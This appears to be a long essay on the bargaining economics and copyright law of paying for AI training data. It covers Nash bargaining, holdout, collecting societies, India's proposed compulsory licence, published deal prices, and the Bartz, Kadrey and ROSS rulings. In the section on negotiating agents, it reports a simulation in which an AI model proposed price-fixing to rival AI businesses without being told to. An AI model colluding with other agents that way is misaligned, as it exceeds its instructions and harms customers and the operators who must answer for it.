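In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two parties will split a gain. If they receive *x* and *y* from a deal, and their outside options are *a* and *b*, they choose the split that makes this product as large as possible:

(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*)

Nash's bargaining rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would earn without a deal. Suppose a model earns 40 with public-domain text and 80 with a publisher's archive, and the archive earns nothing without a builder. The deal then adds 40. If the publisher gets 10 of that, the product is 30 × 10, or 300. An even split gives the highest product, 20 × 20, or 400, so the publisher gets 20 and the builder gets 60. When two parties are dividing money, each gets its outside option plus half of the gain, which is also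 its Shapley value. Synthetic text and other substitutes therefore lower the archive's price by raising the builder's outside option.

The equal split assumes that the parties are otherwise equally placed, and often they aren't. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed parties who take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. When the offers come quickly, each party's share of the gain is proportional to the rate at which the other loses by waiting. If a publisher loses 30% a year and a builder loses 10%, the publisher gets a quarter of the gain, or 10 instead of 20. A newspaper short of cash is therefore in a weak position, although a builder racing to release a model may be in even more of a hurry.

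A publisher that offers non-exclusive licences can sell to two model builders at once, so the second buyer brings in more money but doesn't make it any easier to walk away from the first. A house seller, by contrast, can threaten to sell to another bidder instead. To make builders bid against each other, the publisher has to offer one of them exclusive use and give up the other sale.

### Three owners, together or apart

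Suppose three owners have equally good archives. The builder earns 40 with public-domain text alone, 80 with one archive, 95 with two and 100 with all three. Each archive adds less than the one before, as additional text usually does.

If the owners bargain separately, the builder can tell each of them that it expects to sign the other two. Losing any one archive would then cost it only 5, so each owner gets half of that, 2.5. The owners receive 7.5 in all, although their archives together add 60 to the builder's earnings. If they bargain as one body, the builder has to choose between all three archives and none, so the owners get half of the 60, or 30.

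The Shapley value falls between these figures. The builder adds 40, 80, 95 or 100, depending on whether it arrives first, second, third or last. Its share is the average, 78.75, which leaves 21.25 for the owners.

| How the owners are paid | Each owner | All owners | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deals, each owner treated as the last to sign | 2.50 | 7.50 | 92.50 |
| Shapley value | 7.08 | 21.25 | 78.75 |
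| One joint deal | 10.00 | 30.00 | 70.00 |

Separate owners could reach the Shapley value if their contracts were easier to reopen. The figure of 2.5 assumes that when one owner walks out, the other two keep their old prices. If they could renegotiate, each would ask for more because the builder would depend on fewer archives, so the builder would pay more to keep the third owner. In a 1996 study of wages, the economists Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel showed that such bargaining leads to the Shapley value. But content licences usually fix the price for several years, so the lower figure seems more realistic for owners who negotiate alone.

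### When every owner can block the deal

Suppose instead that the model earns 100 if all three owners sign and 40 otherwise. Each owner can truthfully say that a refusal would cost the builder 60, and can demand half of that. The three demands add up to 90, but the gain is only 60. The builder would be left with 10, less than the 40 it earns from public-domain text, so it would reject the deal unless at least one owner accepted less.

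Economists call this problem holdout. Each owner wants to sign last, when the deal depends on one signature, and it may fail even though all four parties could gain from it. A joint body would help the builder here, because it would ask for 30 and leave the builder with 70. Owners who bargain together therefore raise the price when their archives can replace one another, but may lower it when the builder needs all of them.

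The removal experiments suggest that most pretraining text is replaceable. A builder that can't agree on terms with one newspaper can leave out its articles. An owner is more likely to hold out when one work needs several permissions. A recorded song, for example, usually has one owner for the composition and another for the recording.

An owner can also gain the power to block after training, because removing a source from a finished model is much harder than leaving it out of a future one. Suppose an archive adds 5, its owner can get a court to stop the builder using the current model, and training a replacement costs 20. Without a deal, the builder is left with 75 (95 minus 20). A deal therefore gains 25, and the owner's half is 12.5 instead of 2.5. Jurcys and Fenwick note that the *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles.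 A court may well refuse, but a builder has reason to pay to avoid even a small chance of such an order.

Builders have often trained their models before negotiating with content owners, because negotiating first can delay a product or limit what it does. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in the music-generation company Suno who said he probably wouldn't have invested if it had started with record-label deals.

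Deals can also fail because the builder knows more than the owner about what an archive is worth. A builder can train small models with and without the archive to see how much it helps, while the owner may have little idea. Suppose the archive is equally likely to be worth 10 or 40 to the builder, and the owner must name one price. The archive always sells at 10, but asking 40 brings in 20 on average even though it sells only half the time, so the owner will ask for 40. If the archive is worth only 10, there is no deal, even though both sides would have been happy with a price of 8.

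### How the law changes the price

Courts and legislators affect the price of a licence even when they don't set it, because they decide what happens if there is no licence. The table uses the earlier example of a single archive that raises a model's earnings from 40 to 80.

| Legal position | Builder gets without a deal | Owner gets without a deal | Price of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may train on the archive | 80 | 0 | 0 |
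| Training needs permission, and builders obey | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| The builder has already copied the archive, and the law is unclear | 62 | 12 | 15 |

In the third row, there is a 25% chance that a court will order the builder to pay 60, and a lawsuit costs each side 3. The builder therefore expects to lose 18 by going to court, and the owner expects to gain 12. Settling saves the 6 in legal costs, and splitting that saving equally gives a price of 15.

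A builder that has already trained on an archive may pay for a licence to avoid a lawsuit, and the price would be the same if the archive had hardly improved the model. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that a company wilfully infringed, whether or not the work improved a model. A large licence fee can therefore reflect legal risk more than the value of the data. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed deals and marked four as connected with litigation. They think the parties to such deals were hedging against a court case.

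Free use would not bring every price down to zero. Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue an AI company for infringing it. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit anyway, apparently for access. Scraping software often breaks when a website changes, and scraping may also breach the site's terms of use. Publishers with paywalls can charge for access too, and chatbots that look up and summarise today's news raise separate copyright questions. But the price of text that anyone can read would fall to roughly what a builder saves by receiving it in a convenient form.

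Both sides try to change the law for this reason. Two US senators introduced a bill in July 2025 that would make AI companies liable unless they get the owner's explicit consent. The White House took the builders' side in March 2026, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. It said that training is fair use, left the final decision to the courts, and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing. If either view became law, it would change the terms of every later negotiation, even for companies that had never lobbied for it.

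A recent Indian case shows how quickly an outside option can change. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI over the use of ANI's articles in training. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally treated the training as fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warns developers against reading too much into an interim order. A licence in India therefore still gives developers some protection from a lawsuit, but it probably sells for less than before.

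The judge also reasoned that it would be "economically unviable" to build a language model if training required licences from many sources. A court may therefore be more willing to allow unlicensed copying when licences are hard to negotiate. Sag notes that American courts may also consider whether licensing is feasible. This may give owners a reason to sign a few cheap deals, which they can later cite as proof that a market exists. Builders have a reason to describe their payments as fees for access, to avoid creating that proof.

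### Sag's argument that licensing cannot scale

Sag argues that builders couldn't license everything they train on, even though some publishers have signed licences. One book or post adds almost nothing to a large model, so it isn't worth the cost of a contract. Only owners of very large collections are worth negotiating with, and there are few of them. They also have far too little text. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, and the result would still lack the variety a general model needs.

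Sag also doubts that a collecting society could fill the gap. ASCAP, an American society for songwriters and music publishers, licenses an enormous catalogue in one contract and divides the money according to what people play. It pays members only once they have earned at least $1, or $100 if they want a cheque. Nobody can reliably trace which works shaped a chatbot's answers, so Sag thinks a similar society for language models would have to divide its income equally among everyone whose writing was in the training data. If it collected $1 billion a year and 2 billion people had a claim, each would get 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's minimum. Sag concludes that the payments would work more like a tax than a licence.

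The argument about quantity is hard to answer if builders need permission for everything, but a legislature could require licences for books, newspapers and recorded music while leaving casual posts free to use. Far fewer companies control professional works, and they already have staff who negotiate rights. Builders would still get most of their text from the open web, so they would not need the *Times* to supply 15 trillion tokens.

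A collecting society can pay its members without tracing every use. Societies that license photocopying have long relied partly on surveys of what people copy. A society for training data could measure how much newspapers or medical journals add to a model as a group, then split each group's share according to circulation or number of articles. Some authors would get too much and others too little, which seems tolerable for small sums but would lead to bitter disputes over large ones.

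### Software agents that negotiate for authors

If a contract costs more than the work it covers is worth, one solution is to make contracts much cheaper. Jurcys and Fenwick propose giving each creator an AI agent that negotiates on the creator's terms. A novelist's agent might let researchers analyse a book for free but charge a company 10 cents for commercial use. When a model builder's agent requested the book, the two agents would agree a price or end the negotiation within a fraction of a second, and the novelist's agent would hand over the text only after payment.

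Low negotiating costs could work well for builders by making very small licensing deals possible. At 10 cents each, all 277 million book-sized pieces of a 36-trillion-token corpus would cost about $28 million, which is small next to what leading AI companies spend on computing. A novelist would get 10 cents per novel, and low negotiating costs wouldn't make the novel any harder to replace.

Jurcys and Fenwick largely accept this, but see more promise for agents in uses outside pretraining, such as text that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. A customer may want one particular work for such a use, which gives its owner some bargaining power.

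They also describe ways agents could fail. If a creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, and the buyer's agent gives up after two, they will never agree. If a dozen buyers ask for the same work at once, the creator's agent may raise its price so high that all of them leave. Two co-authors' agents may follow conflicting instructions and block each other.

Agents could also collude. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals, apparently without being told to. Jurcys and Fenwick regard collusion as a danger and suggest that regulators audit the agents' pricing methods. But the same coordination could raise authors' pay. Without it, even millions of agents would leave authors in the position of the three separate owners, each with a work that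 the builder can do without.

### Collective licences and competition law

Owners can coordinate openly through a collecting society, which grants licences on behalf of its members and shares out the income. If 1,000 publishers each signed with 20 builders, they would need 20,000 contracts, whereas a society would need only 1,020, one with each publisher and each builder. Under extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries have used for decades, a society that represents enough owners in a field can also license works by non-members, usually unless they object. This helps builders license the many works whose owners nobody can find.

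A society also changes the price, which makes competition law relevant. The owners in the example raise their income from 7.5 to 30 by agreeing not to undercut one another. When competitors in other industries do this, American law treats it as price-fixing, which is normally illegal even if the price is reasonable.

Music societies have a partial exception. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat their blanket licences as automatically illegal, partly because immediate access to a whole catalogue is a different product from a licence for one song. Under a court-supervised settlement that dates from 1941, ASCAP must offer a licence to anyone who asks, its members remain free to make their own deals, and a judge sets the fee if the parties can't agree. A society under such rules saves money on contracts but can't threaten to withhold its catalogue, so it could not simply demand the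 30 that a joint body gets in the example.

Freelance authors in the United States generally lack the legal protection that lets employees bargain through a union. European Commission guidelines from 2022 are more lenient towards collective bargaining by self-employed people who work alone. A US bill that would have let news publishers bargain jointly with large technology platforms cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but did not become law.

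The two versions of the three-owner example suggest that regulators should be stricter about joint bargaining when archives can replace one another, because it then raises the price. If a builder needs all the archives, joint bargaining can lower the price and save a deal that would otherwise fail. American and European authorities already make a similar distinction for patents, and are more lenient toward companies that pool patents covering different parts of the same device.

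Jia and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement, in which owners form a temporary group for a particular task. For example, a builder that wanted a better model for lawyers would test samples from many sources on small models, then negotiate with the group whose material worked best together. Small owners could contribute to something valuable without joining a permanent society. The owners would still need permission to set a joint price, and nobody yet knows how well tests on small models predict results for large ones.

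### India's plan for a compulsory licence

A compulsory licence removes the need to bargain, because the law lets builders use the works and requires them to pay. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) recommended one. Most of the technology companies it heard from wanted to train without paying, while all of the content companies wanted voluntary licences.

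Under the plan in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), builders could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. Builders would pay a percentage of the revenue from the resulting systems to a single non-profit body, which would pass the money to societies for each type of work. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. Authors who don't belong to a society could claim a share if they registered their works. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that builders would also owe royalties for past training.

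The plan would prevent holdout and spare small companies the cost of negotiating. But the owners' income would depend almost entirely on the official rate. If a model earns 100, a rate of 5% gives the three owners 5, less than they would get by bargaining separately. A rate of 30% gives them as much as a joint deal would. Both sides would therefore have reason to lobby the committee that sets the rate.

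The words "lawful access" might preserve some bargaining. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, asks whether a personal subscription to a database of law journals would count as lawful access if its terms allow only personal use. If so, a builder could get the whole database for the price of one subscription. If not, the database's owner could charge a separate fee for access, and owners with paywalls would do much better than those who publish openly.

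Scaria mainly objects that a licence makes sense only if training without one would infringe copyright, a question the committee did not settle. Scaria also calls the plan a tax on AI developers and expects large record labels and publishers to get the benefits. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association and a member of the committee, dissented. It wanted builders to be free to train on public web pages unless the owner opts out in a form that software can read. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, also favours an opt-out for public data, with ordinary commercial licences for private datasets.

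The committee rejected the opt-out partly because it would help large owners most. Small creators may not know that they can opt out, and they have no way to check whether a builder has respected their choice. This criticism is fair, although the committee's own requirement to register works could exclude many of the same people.

Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to organise payment for AI training. The plan has made little progress since. The public could comment until 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). A second paper, on AI-generated works, was due the same month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports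 that the paper had still not appeared in October and that the committee had gone quiet.

The Delhi ruling has meanwhile changed how the plan compares with owners' alternatives. In 2025 they could weigh it against voluntary licences, which they hoped the courts would force model builders to negotiate. If training turns out to be fair dealing, the alternative may be no payment at all. The ruling also strengthens Scaria's objection, since the government would be charging for something the law already allows.

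### Withholding data together

Owners who can't get a joint licence could refuse to supply their work until builders offer better terms. Vincent and colleagues call this kind of pressure "data leverage". It includes data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data; data poisoning, in which they deliberately make it less useful; and giving their data to a competitor.

A strike has little effect until nearly everyone joins. In the first version of the three-owner example, one striker costs the builder 5, two cost it 20, and all three cost it 60, so two-thirds of the damage comes from the last owner to join. That owner also has the most to gain by breaking the strike. While the other two hold out, adding a single archive raises the builder's earnings from 40 to 80, so its owner can get 20, twice as much as from a joint deal. Once that owner has signed, the other two together can add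 only 20 and must split a payment of 10.

Strikes therefore need some way to keep members from leaving, such as a binding contract, which competition law may forbid. They also work only on material the builder doesn't already have. An author can't withhold a novel already in a builder's collection, but a threat to withhold tomorrow's news or next year's medical research is stronger.

Contributors to large websites have an additional problem because they have usually given the site permission to keep their work. When Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts.

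### Who gets the money when an aggregator signs

Most large deals involve an aggregator, such as a publisher, website or picture library, that controls the work of many people. Jia and colleagues examined 73 deals, and those that disclosed an amount totalled $677.3 million. Only six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and the one published figure for such a share was $2,500. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

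Outside options explain much of who gets paid. If a website can license its users' posts without asking them again, it gains nothing by negotiating with them. The same is true of a newspaper that owns its employees' articles. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas' list of 24 major deals, only seven paid the original creators. One exception was the French newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25% of the licensing revenue. They won this through their union, which could make trouble for the newspaper even though no single reporter could block the licence.

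Aggregators' interests can also change. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2001, freelance writers objected when the *New York Times* put their articles in electronic databases without further payment. The newspaper argued that requiring permission would "irrevocably thwart" technological progress, and AI companies now make a similar argument against the newspaper. The freelancers won, but by then the *Times* had begun asking them to sign over their electronic rights as a condition of work. A new legal right for authors may achieve little if publishers' standard contracts can require authors to sign it over.

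The singer Taylor Swift did better against an aggregator because she had an unusually good outside option. Her first record label owned the recordings of her early albums, but she had kept the rights to the songs she wrote. When a music manager she distrusted bought the label, she re-recorded the albums and could offer film-makers and advertisers her own versions, which greatly reduced the value of the originals. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, record labels responded by adding longer and broader bans on re-recording to their contracts.

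The terms of early AI licences may prove hard to change. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that today's prices and intermediaries' cuts could soon become normal. A clause promising a seller that nobody else will get a better price would make this more likely. Many sellers like such clauses, and Jurcys and Fenwick list them among possible protections for creators. But a builder that has promised this to 100 publishers can't pay one of them an extra $1 million without paying the other 99 the same, so it has a strong reason to refuse any increase.

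## What has been paid for training data, and what the courts have changed

A model builder may pay for data because it improves the model, because the owner controls the only convenient way to get it, or because the owner might sue. Only the first kind of payment measures what the data contributes. The amount alone doesn't show why the builder paid, but each kind of payment should depend on something different. A payment for better performance should rise with how much the data improves the model, a payment for access with how hard the data is to get another way, and a payment to avoid a lawsuit with the damages a court might award.

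### The few public prices

Most buyers and sellers keep their prices secret. Jia and colleagues found no amount for 57 of their 73 deals, so the $677.3 million total covers only the other 16. These published prices probably aren't typical, because a company listed on a stock exchange will often tell investors about a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, while a small magazine has little reason to announce one worth $20,000. News publishers were the sellers in 26 of the 73 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24.

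The largest published price is the roughly $250 million over five years that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp for use of its journalism in May 2024, five months after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI. Part of the payment is in credits for OpenAI's software, and the deal covers showing articles in ChatGPT's answers as well as training. The yearly payment of about $50 million is at most 1.4% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, which Jia and colleagues put at more than $3.5 billion, and 0.4% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Jia and colleagues found no public sign that such contracts pay more as the buyer's revenue grows. A fixed fee protects a publisher if the product fails, but the builder keeps all the growth if it succeeds.

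News Corp has since sold its content again, this time to Meta for use in AI products, in a deal worth up to $50 million a year (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). Together, the two contracts could bring in $100 million a year for the same articles, as one would expect of a good that any number of buyers can use at once.

Tobitt also lists OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups. The publisher of the *Times of India* could receive around $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group $3 million, a tenth of News Corp's price or less. The improvement to OpenAI's models probably didn't differ by exactly that much. Advertising and subscriptions bring in less per reader in India, and a lawsuit there may be less of a threat, but we can't tell from the prices alone which of these mattered.

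Google's payment of $60 million a year to Reddit is easier to interpret as a fee for access, since Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. Reddit has been trying to close off other ways of getting those posts. It has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and according to Tobitt, a judge let the lawsuit continue after finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get around access controls and obtain Reddit's material through other companies' scraping software. If Reddit wins, it could charge more for access, although its posts would be no more useful for training.

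### Dollars per million words

Book publishers have sold licences by the title. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train AI on selected non-fiction books, half of the $5,000 per title that an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay. Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had pirated came to about $3,100 per title.

To compare these prices per word, we assume that a book has 100,000 words and a typical Reddit post or comment has 30. When Reddit was preparing to go public in early 2024, it had more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments.

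| Text | Price | Price per million words |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title for three years | $50,000 |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | About $3,100 a title | $31,000 |
| Reddit posts and comments | $60 million a year | About $120 a year |
| New text at Kandpal and Raffel's typing rate | $2.14 per thousand words | $2,140 |

A word from a HarperCollins book costs about 140 times as much per year of use as a word from Reddit. The difference could partly reflect how much the books improve the model, since the buyer chose non-fiction and presumably expected it to help. But every title had the same price, regardless of how much it would help.

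Developers also could not pay the book price for most of their training text. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the size Alibaba used for Qwen3, would cost about $1.4 trillion at $5,000 per 100,000 words, and about $3.3 billion a year at Reddit's rate. A developer can afford $5,000 a title for a few thousand books only because it gets nearly all its other text for far less, usually for free.

Images are also cheap. The stock-image company Freepik told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies at 2 to 4 cents each. At those prices, the whole collection would cost $4 million to $8 million. Many other companies have large collections of ordinary photographs, and the experiments on image generators suggest that one collection can often replace another.

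### From training to answering questions

AI companies increasingly pay for content that a chatbot looks up while it answers a question. If someone asks whether tomorrow's train strike is still on, the chatbot searches for recent articles, adds their text to the question, and writes an answer based on them. The model's weights don't change, so the chatbot must fetch the articles again the next time someone asks.

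Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. He found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that by September 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Kelly's classifications are also hard to check, because most of the contracts aren't public.

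Still, such a shift makes sense because builders already have many publishers' old articles but not their future ones. Builders can also pay by use, since they know which articles a chatbot has fetched, whereas nobody can reliably trace an answer to the texts that shaped the model's weights. In 2025 Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from a $5-a-month subscription. But ProRata, another company that promised to share its revenue with publishers, had not yet paid them as far as Kelly knew.

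Some sellers want customers more than fees. The review site Yelp has a deal with OpenAI that includes a button for requesting a quote. When a ChatGPT user looks for a plumber, Yelp can gain a paying lead without charging OpenAI for the reviews. Kelly expects the *Times* to settle its lawsuit on similar terms, with OpenAI helping to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT. OpenAI would then pay little cash even if the newspaper's articles were very valuable to the chatbot.

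The *Times*'s deals show how hard it can be to isolate a price for training. Kelly's list goes back to the newspaper's $100 million agreement with Google in 2023, which also covered subscriptions and marketing tools. In 2025 the newspaper agreed to let Amazon use its journalism, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon can train models on the articles and also use them in answers from Alexa, its voice assistant. The contract doesn't need to divide the fee between those uses.

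Publishers have kept selling content to more than one AI company. The Associated Press, a news agency, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and made a deal with Anthropic in November 2026. Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, signed with OpenAI in 2024 and with Meta in November 2026.

Publishers and other website owners are also trying to make unpaid use of their content harder. Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed the Really Simple Licensing standard when it launched in September 2025. It lets a website state its terms in a file that software can read, such as a charge each time an AI company collects a page or uses it in an answer. A related collective negotiates for its members. In early 2026 the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News and the *Telegraph* formed the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) to develop shared technical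 standards and licensing terms. If these projects work, they will raise the price of access, but they won't make an article harder to replace as training data.

This shift is good news for many publishers, but it weakens the case for the dataset as the main asset. That case is about the examples a model learns from. An article that a chatbot reads at answer time is valuable because it provides new information after training. A publisher could earn a great deal from such articles even if removing its entire archive from training made no measurable difference.

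### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

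In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic for using their books to develop its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning the printed books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

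Alsup then allowed the owners of many of the pirated books to sue as a class. The final list had about 482,000 titles. At the legal minimum of $750 for each infringed work, damages would have been about $360 million. At the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement, they would have exceeded $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

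The payment is more than twice the total of all the prices that Jia and colleagues found, but it is almost no evidence of how much the books contributed to Claude. Anthropic paid the same gross amount for each eligible title, whether it was a bestseller or an obscure manual. To be eligible, a book had to come from one of two pirate libraries, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in time. The payment did not cover unregistered books, however useful they were, or books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

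If buying and scanning a book costs $20, Anthropic could have obtained all 482,000 titles for less than $10 million. It therefore paid nearly all of the $1.5 billion for having pirated them. The $3,100 a book may be a reasonable guide to what other companies risk by doing the same, but it isn't a guide to the price of a training licence. Mills reports that the figure already appears in other lawsuits as a benchmark for damages.

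The ruling may even have lowered that price. If other judges agree with Alsup, a builder that can't reach terms with a publisher can buy a second-hand copy of each book, scan it and train on it for much less than HarperCollins' $5,000 a title. But other courts don't have to follow Alsup, and a licence still spares the builder the work of scanning and the risk of a different ruling. Private databases and news that hasn't been published yet also can't be bought second-hand.

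### Competition from machine-written books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Chhabria also considered training highly transformative, but he disagreed with Alsup about the harm it might do. Alsup had compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because one person can use a language model to produce an enormous number of competing books in very little time.

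The authors had relied mainly on two kinds of harm, and Chhabria rejected both. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed it producing no more than 50 words from any of them. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees, but Chhabria held that they could not claim this as a harm.

The authors might have won on market dilution, the argument that a flood of machine-written books could reduce sales of human-written ones, even if none of them copied any particular book. Chhabria suggested that ordinary romance and spy novels could be especially vulnerable. But the authors offered almost no evidence of this, so Meta won. The decision bound only the thirteen authors in the case, and Chhabria stressed that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

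A dilution claim would compensate authors for lost sales rather than for how much their books improved a model, and the two amounts can be very different. Suppose a romance novelist's books contribute almost nothing to Llama because it was trained on thousands of similar ones. Machine-written romances could still take half of the novelist's readers. Leaving the novelist's books out of the training data wouldn't help much, because a model trained on everyone else's romances could write the same competing novels.

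That would make it hard for a court to decide how much of the loss came from copying one author's work. But it could also let authors argue as a group that they are harmed by models that couldn't exist without a great deal of human writing, even if no single author is irreplaceable.

Chhabria was not persuaded that paying for books would halt AI development. He reasoned that if copyrighted works are as necessary to training as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. This is a fair answer to the claim that payment is impossible, but it doesn't show how much they should pay.

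### Legal summaries and a rival search engine

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training concerned a much smaller product, a search engine for lawyers built by ROSS Intelligence. A user typed a legal question, and the program returned passages from about 10 million court opinions. The opinions were free to use, but ROSS had trained the program partly on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

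ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos to train its program, according to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these examples which passages answered which questions.

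Writing the questions took effort, so the memo writers used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law that its editors attach to court opinions. They turned thousands of headnotes into questions. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises, and the passages the writers graded as great answers were most often the linked ones.

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them. ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. The court accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), but it also considered the purpose of the training, and both companies were using the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law.

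ROSS also competed openly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, charged similar prices, and won some of Westlaw's customers. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that market harm counted against ROSS because the company was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

ROSS pointed out that it had used less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its defence because the court treated each headnote as a complete work. ROSS could also have written its questions from the free opinions, and Brinsa quotes the court as saying that, "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

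ROSS's ability to write its own questions would have limited what Thomson Reuters could charge in a negotiation, but in court it made the copying harder to excuse. A builder that calls a source easy to replace may therefore save money on a licence but weaken its defence if it has already copied the source.

Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to the account of the arguments in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. It had good commercial reasons to refuse, since ROSS was trying to take its subscribers.

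### How far the ROSS ruling reaches

The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Unlike a chatbot, ROSS's program wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points to two other differences from the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from.

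The ruling binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The California judges who handled *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are under a different appeals court. But lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The Copyright Alliance thinks the *Thomson Reuters* ruling should worry generative AI companies (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). There is a reasonable case for this, because the court refused to treat training as a separate purpose and asked what the finished product would do. A publisher can ask the same question about a chatbot that summarises the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper. The argument is weaker for a general model that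 writes computer code, translates letters and answers questions about cooking, since most of its uses don't compete with any one publisher.

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because protecting the words would also give someone control of the idea.

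The objection has some force here because Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes under 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language, so two editors summarising the same point of law might easily write nearly the same sentence. The court answered that an editor still has to choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to express them. Brinsa adds that the court left open whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeated a judge's words exactly.

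This disagreement matters for data suppliers as well as legal publishers. Much of what AI companies now buy is short questions, answers and explanations written by experts. If copyright readily protects such text, its owners can sue over copying as well as rely on secrecy and contracts. If it doesn't, a competitor that obtains the text faces less legal risk in using it.

### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

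Content owners can also claim market harm by arguing that an AI company should have bought a licence and deprived them of the fee by not doing so. This argument is circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the copying requires permission, and whether it does is the question before the court.

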